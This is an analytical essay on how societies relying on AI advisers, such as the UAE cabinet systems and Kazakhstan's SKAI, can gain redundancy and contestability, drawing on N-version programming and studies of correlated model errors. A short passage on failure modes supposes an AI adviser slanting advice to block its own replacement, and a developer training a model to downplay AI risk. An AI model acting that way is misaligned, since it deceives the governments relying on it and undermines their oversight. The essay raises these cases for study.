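# Institutional redundancy and contestability in societies that rely on AI advice

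## How a society comes to depend on AI advice, and the ways the advice can fail

An AI adviser is an AI system whose output people use to decide what to believe or do, while a person or body formally makes the decision. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a dose uses one, and so does a cabinet that asks a government system about a draft law. When many people and institutions take advice from the same few systems, a fault in one system can mislead all its users at once. Redundancy and contestability in institutions limit the damage. Redundancy means having more than one way to do a job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. Contestability means that affected people or institutions can, in practice, challenge a decision or the advice behind it and get it changed.

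The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has announced that a single AI system will advise almost all of its federal government. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet, a ministerial council for development and the boards of all federal entities and government companies from January 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* said the system would support these bodies' decisions, analyse them in real time and give technical advice. The National's opinion article *The UAE has much to gain from an AI-enabled government adviser* (2025) pointed out that the system would have no vote.

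Little is public about what the system has done since. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*, a one-sentence web page, describes it in the present tense as an advisory member of all these boards, but gives no example of a board that has consulted it or of advice it has given.

More is known about a newer system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, which the UAE Cabinet launched on 2 September 2026. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisers. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, they assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item before the Cabinet, compare it with practice abroad, and recommend a course of action, drawing on "an approved set of inputs and sources". The system also follows up on ministers' decisions. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved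 a way of issuing its decisions with the support of agentic AI, which can carry out a task of several steps without new instructions for each one.

The Dubai Media Office did not name the underlying model, its maker or the people who approve the sources. It also did not mention the National Artificial Intelligence System of 2025. Middle East AI News, a newsletter that discloses that it uses AI in its writing, treats the two as stages of one programme. This may be right, but the official account does not confirm it.

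Other parts of the state are moving the same way. The Cabinet had earlier approved an AI system for planning and drafting legislation, built on what the Dubai Media Office described as the largest national database of laws. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that the Executive Council of the emirate of Abu Dhabi held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform in September 2026, and that AI tools shaped the discussion of public programmes. The federal government plans to move half of its services and operations to agentic AI within two years, as Dubai Eye 103.8's *H.H. Sheikh Mohammed* reported. In November it presented the FedAI platform, which The National covered in *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

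### SKAI, the board member in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has given an AI system a vote. Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund, holds stakes in the national oil, uranium and telecoms companies, among others, and has $96 billion in assets. The government is its only shareholder and the prime minister chairs its board. In September 2025 a system named SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined that board, and the fund presented it to the public a week later, in Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), as an independent digital director with voting rights. SKAI runs on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and analyses the board's decisions since 2008 along with internal and external regulations. Its vote extends to strategic, financial and governance matters, according to Marabai, in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

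SKAI, a computer program, took part in six of Samruk-Kazyna's seven board meetings in 2025, according to a table in the fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The fund attributes members' absences to "objective reasons", which does not explain why SKAI missed a meeting. The table does not record votes, so it does not show whether SKAI has ever opposed the other directors.

The fullest account of SKAI at work concerns its first meeting, in October 2025. Khodjayev (2025), in *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights*, had reported beforehand that SKAI would take part under a testing regime. SKAI told the board that purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% over nine months, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. It also gave figures of 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier.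 The number of contracts had therefore risen seventeenfold while the number of producers fell. A change in the method of counting or a misprint might explain this, but a director ought to question it. Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) records no question about it and no vote by SKAI. The same office's account of a later meeting, *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting* (2026), does not mention SKAI.

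SKAI's independence is also doubtful. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, including four independent directors, all four of them human. SKAI runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's own portfolio companies. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana, a Central Asian news agency, that SKAI has only one vote, that people will write its prompts, and that the public will never learn how they phrase them. One vote in eight matters only when the seven human directors split almost evenly. Any influence SKAI has probably comes from the analysis that the other directors read before they vote, as with any other AI adviser.

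### When the bodies that check one another ask the same source

Suppose that the board of a state-owned company in the UAE approves a new port, a ministerial council reviews the plan and the Cabinet signs it off. If all three bodies asked the same adviser whether traffic would justify the cost, and none made its own estimate, the port was examined only once. The adviser has become a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. It may also end up evaluating its own advice, since the 2025 plan has one system both supporting decisions and analysing them.

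The 32 advisers of the Cabinet AI Advisor do not remove this problem, because they cover different questions. An adviser on economic impact, for example, is not a backup for an adviser on environmental impact. The advisers also draw on the same approved sources and may share a model.

Something similar could happen in Kazakhstan, where the fund Samruk-Kazyna intends SKAI to serve both supervisors and those they supervise. More than 35 AI agents are already in use in areas such as finance, procurement and legal support. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes how they feed into one platform, SKAI Assistant, which the fund is extending to its portfolio companies from 2026. The fund aims for up to 70% of decisions to have AI support within two years. Its *Annual Report 2025* calls the result a unified ecosystem. A company might then prepare a purchase with SKAI's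 help and send it to a board that relies on SKAI to judge it.

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev made a related complaint about the fund on 1 December 2026. Samruk-Kazyna writes its own procurement rules, makes the purchases and checks compliance, which he called a clear conflict of interest (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). He also criticised ineffective boards of directors. His remarks concerned the organisation and its managers, but the objection about procurement also applies to software that supplies figures to both the buyers and the board that oversees them.

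None of this shows that any of these bodies has made a mistake because of a shared adviser. "National Artificial Intelligence System" might be a label for several separate products, and ministers might often overrule their advice. Sharing an adviser also gives a small board expertise it could not hire, and ministries that work from the same figures spend less time disputing them.

Those attractions increase dependence, often without any decree. One of the fund's oil-industry systems cut the time for preparing a decision on waterflooding (injecting water into a reservoir to push out more oil) from 40 hours to 2, and any sensible manager would use it. At first the engineers can still do the calculation themselves and will notice an odd result. But once a company plans its work around two-hour decisions, it has little reason to keep paying people who can do the work the older way, and after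 some years that method may be found only in a manual. The fund has reported no such loss of skill, but the incentive to let the skill lapse is still there, and it would be just as strong in a tax office or a hospital.

### The longtermist argument

Longtermists hold that the effect of present choices on the far future is a moral priority. They are especially concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Some hope that AI advice will reduce this risk.

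Goldhaber argues in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that AI advisers could help people avoid a dangerous intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design more capable successors, which do the same in turn, faster than people can respond. The argument depends on three conditions. People must turn to AI advisers and trust them. The advisers must deserve that trust by using reliable methods for finding out what is true. And different advisers must have enough common ground for people and other advisers to trust one another's reasoning. If all three hold, and an intelligence explosion really is dangerous, the advisers will warn against it. Everyone will also know that everyone else has received the same warning, which makes it easier for rival governments to hold back together. Goldhaber adds that nobody should build the advisers to favor a particular policy, since that would destroy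 the trust the plan depends on.

If relying on AI advice makes a society safer, much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the advisers don't deserve that reliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% without AI advice and 2% with sound advice. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the advisers are unsound on the questions that matter most, and that the chance of catastrophe is then 50%, because people follow the bad advice and have stopped checking it. The overall chance of catastrophe with the advisers is 4.4%. This is less than half the original risk, so relying on them was the better choice, but more than half of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that they are unsound. If the chance of unsound advisers were 20%, the overall risk would be 11.6%, and society would be better off without them.

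The argument therefore depends on how likely the advisers are to be wrong when it matters, and on how well society can still notice errors and recover from them. Goldhaber concedes that it may be too hard to establish whether their advice is wise, and that many groups will have reason to advertise their AI as truthful when it is not. A reader's comment under a second essay, Goldhaber's *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, adds that AI systems learn fastest in fields with plenty of data or feedback, such as games, mathematics and coding, and may lag in philosophy and long-range strategy. Whether to halt a technology is a question of long-range strategy, so a good record on questions with checkable answers is weaker evidence than it seems for trusting the advice on which the longtermist argument depends.

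The argument is also in tension with redundancy. Goldhaber wants advisers to share a foundation, and worries that otherwise some groups will listen to cautious models while others race ahead. However, a backup is useful only if it can differ from what it backs up. A single adviser for everyone would make coordination easiest, but nobody would be in a position to notice if the coordinated answer was wrong. A shared foundation and redundancy are compatible up to a point. Scientists share standards of evidence and still catch one another's mistakes, because they work in separate laboratories with separate data. Advisers could likewise follow common rules for showing their reasoning while coming from different makers and learning from different material.

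### Another answer, and a way to act on it

Redundancy supplies another answer. Contestability supplies a way to act on a challenge. An institution can have either one without the other.

Suppose a housing office turns down a family on an AI adviser's recommendation. The office also runs a second adviser, from a different maker, which recommends approval. The redundancy has worked in that it produced a second answer, but this doesn't help the family if the disagreement stays in a log file. To contest the refusal, the family has to learn that AI advice played a part, see reasons specific enough to argue with, and reach someone with the time and authority to reverse it.

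If the family can appeal, but the appeal tribunal consults the same AI adviser that the housing office used, the appeal will probably lead to the same result. A tribunal with its own investigators, or just with members who know the housing rules well, would provide the missing second answer without AI.

Institutions need both properties as much as families do. SKAI's advice is easy to contest inside Samruk-Kazyna's boardroom, at least formally, because seven people can outvote it. A supplier that loses a contract would find the advice harder to contest if the prompts stay secret, as Polovinko expects. The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor likewise operates under rules that protect the confidentiality of Cabinet business. Cabinets have good reasons for secrecy, but it may prevent a regulator or company that loses a decision from ever seeing the advice it would need to rebut.

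### Four kinds of failure

Advice can fail in four ways that call for different safeguards.

Honest error is wrong advice that nobody intended. For example, an AI adviser that learned from outdated rainfall records might wrongly tell every ministry that a dam is safe. SKAI could fail in this way because it draws on the past decisions of a fund that Tokayev now associates with inefficiency and corruption, and a system that learns from old decisions can repeat their faults.

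Capture occurs when an adviser's maker, a government or an intruder controls its output for their own ends. For example, a developer might train its model to play down the dangers of AI, so that governments asking it about regulation get a reassuring reply. Goldhaber regards this as a serious prospect because developers have an incentive to train such worries away. Capture can also happen without changes to the model, since whoever approves the sources for a cabinet's adviser has considerable power over what the cabinet hears.

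Advice is deceptive when an AI system slants it to serve its own aims, which its users do not share. For example, an AI adviser might warn a government against funding a more capable successor because the successor would replace it, but present the warning as a judgement about safety. David Mannheim, whom Goldhaber quotes, has pointed out that AI systems working on their successors are guaranteeing their own replacement. The adviser's warning might even be correct, but users cannot tell from the advice alone whether it comes from sound judgement or self-preservation, so they cannot know how far to trust the adviser next time.

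Loss of service means that advice becomes unavailable because of an outage, a price rise, a sanction or a supplier's decision. For example, if a foreign government forbids a company to serve a country, that country's ministries can lose their adviser overnight. A government that rents access from a foreign company depends on that company's continued consent. Kazakhstan has some protection because SKAI runs on a domestic machine and its data stay in the country, but it would still lose the service if that one machine broke down.

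These kinds of failure sometimes overlap. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, is honest error if it is an accident of training, but capture if the maker leaves it in place because flattered customers come back. The difference matters in practice because a maker will usually help to correct an accident but may resist correcting something that brings in money.

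The obvious defence against all four is to ask more than one adviser. How much that helps depends on correlated error, the tendency of advisers to be wrong on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer. Suppose two advisers are each wrong on one question in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only about one question in a hundred, and a user who compares their answers will usually have some warning of a mistake. If they always make the same mistakes, both will be wrong on one question in ten, and the second adviser will make the user more confident without exposing any errors. Two advisers that fail on the same question with different answers are less dangerous, because the user can see that they disagree and look further.

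Real advisers fall somewhere between these extremes, and researchers have measured how much the errors of current language models overlap. Errors overlap because models learn from much of the same text, their makers copy one another's methods, and governments may give every adviser the same official statistics. If a ministry publishes a wrong unemployment figure, two models from rival companies can both repeat it, and a minister who consults both will take the second answer as confirmation of the first.

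## Independently written programs that failed together: the Knight–Leveson experiment

Engineers encountered correlated error long before AI advisers existed, when they tried to make aircraft and railway software safer by duplicating it. A second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first, so it gives no protection against them. N-version programming is meant to solve this problem. Several teams each write their own version from the same specification of what the program must do, without talking to each other. All N versions then run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority output.

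The method depends on the versions failing independently, since joint failures are then far rarer than single ones. Some advocates concluded that the individual versions need not be very good, and one proposal was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists. The method was in use by the mid-1980s. Two different programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Neither arrangement can detect a mistake that both programs make in the same way.

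### One problem, 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported the first experiment designed to test independence rigorously. Knight and Leveson asked 27 advanced students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for part of a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read a set of radar points, check fifteen conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the work among themselves. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests differed for each program because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

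Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure. They estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about twenty years of real use.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, and the average program failed on about 700.

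But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two failed on 551 of them, three on 343, four on 242, and between five and eight on the remaining 119.

Some overlap would occur by chance, so the question is how much. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the shares of inputs on which each program fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

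The chance P₁ that exactly one fails follows in the same way, and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million inputs, this comes to 127 expected joint failures, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reanalysed the data. The actual number was ten times higher. Knight and Leveson measured the gap in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much a count varies by chance. Their result was 100.51, far above the 2.33 at which they would have rejected independence, a threshold that chance alone exceeds one time in a hundred.

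Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so a shared classroom does not explain the joint failures. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and some were simple reasoning mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong answers at a computer's limited precision.

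Voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson later reported in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the average failure rate across the possible three-program systems was 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the same programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of almost forty, although building it would still have been the right decision. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some of the voting systems were less reliable than some of the single programs.

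### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three former students argued that the experiment had not tested the method properly. They said N-version programming was a rigorous process with rules for isolating the teams and communicating with them, and called the work of the experiment's student programmers casual. In a UCLA study that followed such rules, they said, only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted.

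Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition, and that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, since two programs can contain different mistakes and still fail on the same input, and a vote compares only their outputs. The UCLA group had not published a statistical test of independence.

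The critics also said that 200 tests were far too few for critical software, but those tests were only the entry requirement, and the students had already tested their own programs. In other work, Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to uncover the faults behind joint failures. A plausible reason is that test designers overlook the same cases as programmers.

Another complaint was that the experiment's six-page specification left little room for variety, whereas UCLA's ran to 64 pages. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer document left programmers fewer choices because it prescribed the algorithms in detail. That seems right, and it matters for AI advice too. If a ministry sends three advisers the same long briefing and prescribes the method of analysis, it removes some of the differences it is paying for.

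One of the critics' arguments applies better to advice than to aircraft. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failing versions produce similar errors, because otherwise no wrong answer wins the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no answer has also failed. This is true of a flight computer, but a minister whose three advisers all disagree can often postpone the decision.

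Later evidence supported Knight and Leveson in rejecting the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt and colleagues tested 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. The group included John Kelly, one of the critics. The objection that the programmers were students, not professionals, was never settled, and it applies equally to the critics' own experiments.

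Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with AI systems that write software (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. More than half of these made no mistakes in a million inputs. The others often failed together. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written with different companies' tools and in different languages made this mistake. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

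Voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a threefold improvement, compared with more than seventeenfold for the students' programs. Voting did remove the worst outcomes, since the least reliable single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the least reliable group of three failed on only 419. It could not remove mistakes that two of the three programs shared.

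### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown mathematically why such similarity matters.

Imagine all the teams that might have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those teams whose version would fail on it, so that θ measures how hard the input is. The chance that one randomly chosen version fails is the average of θ over all inputs. Two versions written in complete isolation both fail on a particular input x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

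chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another, and it is positive unless every input is equally hard. So when difficulty varies, versions will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers have never met or read the same book. One version's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes it more likely that the other has failed too.

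Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another 60%, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of cases, not the 25% that independence predicts. The difference is small because the two conditions are similar. It can be proportionally much larger when errors are rare and concentrated. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, no version fails on the input that makes up 99% of use, and four rare inputs account for all the failures. A single version fails 0.58% of the time and two versions fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as independence predicts.

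Extra versions therefore improve reliability less than they would if failures were independent. For one assumed pattern of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with five under the independence formula. On inputs that most versions would get wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. If 60% of possible advisers would get a question wrong, one adviser chosen at random is wrong 60% of the time and a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. As more advisers are added, a wrong majority becomes almost certain.

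### Choosing methods that differ

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the versions come from deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own measure of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

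The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. With a negative covariance, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose that half of a ministry's questions are about law and half are about arithmetic. One adviser gets 2% of the legal questions wrong and no others, and a second gets 2% of the arithmetic questions wrong and no others. Each is wrong on 1% of all questions, but they are never wrong on the same question.

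In practice this is hard to achieve. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the Knight–Leveson programs. They found a negative one in another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived in their review. A method that differs more may also be less accurate, and the lost accuracy can outweigh the benefit of the difference. There is no simple rule for two-out-of-three voting, and versions produced by three different methods can do worse than three versions produced by one method.

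Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. Airbus used different software versions in its A320 family, but Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and systems engineers. Talking to each other helps them catch errors in the specification, which voting will not catch if every team works from the same faulty document.

A buyer also cannot measure how independent two versions are when failures must be extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no practical experiment could justify assuming that two versions are independent. Even to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses, a buyer would need to see about 46,000 uses without a failure. A cabinet will never ask its advisers that many comparable questions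 about wars or pandemics.

### What a small common cause does to the arithmetic

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate the damage. A common-cause failure is a failure of several backups at once for one shared reason, such as a flood that reaches every pump in a building. The beta-factor model divides each component's chance of failure, p, into two parts. A fraction β of it comes from a common cause, and the rest is the component's own. The model assumes that the common cause, when it occurs, brings down every component in the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. The chance that all N components fail is then approximately

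βp + [(1 − β)p]ᴺ.

If three advisers are each wrong on 1% of questions, and a tenth of each one's errors have a cause common to all three, then all three will be wrong on one question in a thousand because of the common cause, and on fewer than one in a million (0.009³) by coincidence.

| Number of advisers | All wrong, if errors are independent | All wrong, if a tenth of errors have a common cause |
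|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 999 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 1,000 |

The second adviser brings almost all of the benefit. After that, only reducing the common cause of errors helps much. If only a hundredth of the errors were shared, two advisers would both be wrong about once in 5,000 questions, which is better than any number of advisers could do when a tenth are shared. A government with two advisers from different makers would probably gain more by giving them separate sources of data than by hiring a third.

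These figures are for cases where all the advisers are wrong, which is what matters if a single dissent is enough to make someone investigate. A minister who follows the majority is worse off, because two wrong advisers out of three can mislead the minister. If wrong advisers give the same wrong answer, this happens about once in 800 questions.

The model is also too pessimistic for some problems. No input in the 1986 experiment caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right every time. The students' shared mistakes were common misunderstandings that some of them avoided. A false statistic in a source that every adviser uses is more like the flood, because it misleads all of them, however many there are.

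### When backups make a system less safe

All these calculations assume that adding a backup leaves everything else unchanged. The political scientist Scott Sagan disputed this after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American officials rushed to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he argued that more guards could reduce security through common-mode errors, shirking and overcompensation.

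A common-mode error here is a fault in one part that defeats the others as well. For example, a new guard might help thieves, and would know how to get past the other guards. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. AI advisers carry a similar risk, since every additional system that reads confidential cabinet papers gives an intruder another way to get at them.

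Shirking occurs when people relax because they expect others to do the work. Two guards watching the same fence may each watch it less carefully than one guard alone. Bunn (2004) observes in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that guards affect one another's performance, which the usual treatment of redundant technical parts ignores. Adding a second AI adviser may make the official who is supposed to check both less careful, even though it does not reduce the first adviser's effort.

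Overcompensation means taking greater risks because the backups make them seem safe. For example, the manager of a well-guarded site might agree to store more dangerous material there.

The three mechanisms may not be equally important. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Common-mode error could make the system less secure overall. Shirking wasted effort and made that effect worse, but overcompensation did not make extra guards backfire. However, these results depend on the simulation's assumptions, including how much extra risk people take.

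For AI advice, overcompensation may matter more than it did in that model. In the example where advisers share a tenth of their errors, going from one adviser to three makes a unanimous mistake ten times rarer. If the ministry responds by letting through ten times as many decisions without checking them itself, it will suffer as many undetected mistakes as before. If it believes the errors are independent, it will think it can let through ten thousand times as many without suffering more mistakes.

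## Asking several AI models instead of one

*AI in Government* (prue, 2025) uses the term "ensemble governance" for a process in which a government puts a critical question to several different AI models, compares their answers and leaves the decision to a person. prue wants the strictest rules on model diversity where the stakes are highest, as in national security, the courts and essential infrastructure. A US Department of Defense policy of the 1960s to 1980s set a precedent by requiring that at least two factories be able to make each critical chip.

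A government can also spread models across agencies, so that the tax office uses one maker's model and the central bank another's. This limits how many agencies one model's mistake can affect, but nobody will notice the mistake unless the agencies compare their models' answers. Asking several models the same question gives the decision-maker a chance to notice it, because disagreement among the answers is a reason to look further.

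Either arrangement works well against a fault that affects only one company's model. prue describes two such faults from spring 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable after the company began using users' approval votes in training, and xAI's Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on other subjects. Anyone who compared Grok's answers with a rival's would have seen that something was wrong.

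Mistakes shared by models from different makers are harder to catch. Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would, because its failures are correlated. Whether several AI advisers avoid this problem depends on how often they are wrong about the same things.

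### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly from the generation of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, released in 2024. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions.

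Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match 33% of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choices. For the résumés, Kim and colleagues compared each model's ratings with a human's and found that the models tended to deviate from the human in the same direction.

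Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared somewhat more errors. Also, the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A buyer who picks the best model from each of three companies therefore gets less variety than the number of companies suggests.

Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, ranging from Cohere's Command R of August 2024 to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models had no internet access or other tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, answering 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.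 Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is right for someone who already knows which model is best. But the average model scored only 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so a ministry that chose one model without knowing which was best would probably have done worse than the vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but each question had four options, and if 15 people had guessed at random, at least one of them would have been right on 98.7%. The 98.4% is therefore not evidence that the group had the right answer and merely failed to pick it out.

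All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so a unanimous answer was correct at least 95% of the time. But sending every disagreement to a lawyer would have meant sending about two-thirds of the questions. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models did not have or on a court ruling issued after their training, so adding another model, from any developer, would not have supplied the missing information.

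### The effective number of advisers

A simple formula converts correlation into a number of independent advisers. Suppose each adviser's error has variance σ². The average of n independent advisers then has an error variance of σ²/n. If the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is instead

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The n advisers are therefore worth as much as this many independent ones:

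effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

This equals n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. As in the beta-factor model, the shared part of the error sets a limit that adding advisers cannot remove. Kim and colleagues' 60% cannot be used directly in the formula because it is not a correlation.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured the correlation between AI models' forecasting errors. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of the event in each of 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models saw only the question and its background, and could not search for news. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro cites an earlier range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

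| Correlation of errors | 2 advisers | 3 advisers | 10 advisers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (middle of the human range) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.77 (the three models) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Three models are worth about 1.2 independent models, while three people are worth about 2.1 independent people. Spiro gives 1.3 for the three models, but that is the limit for any number of models at this correlation.

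The comparison probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Two forecasters who always answer close to 50% will both be about 0.5 too low when the event happens and about 0.5 too high when it does not. Their errors will be almost perfectly correlated even if their reasoning has nothing in common. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects events that the models could not have foreseen. The human range also comes from other studies. Still, all three models shared a bias toward overestimating how likely events were to happen.

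In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi problems from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Fermi problems ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. Numerical errors can cancel, so averaging is more likely to help here than voting is on multiple-choice questions. The models were small by current standards, answered without looking anything up, and had their extended reasoning modes switched off.

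The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two answers from different models. Thirty answers were therefore equivalent to 1.10 independent ones if they came from one model, and 1.65 if they came from different models. Asking one model thirty times and averaging the answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been at least 74% if the errors on each problem had been independent and equally likely to be above or below the truth. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which explained about a sixth of the error shared by repeated answers from one model.

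These were small or older models, but the most recent evidence points the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers to a question, on 400 pairs for which the right choice was known. Each was correct 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. The correlation was 0.20 for five small open-weight models, which were right only 66% of the time.

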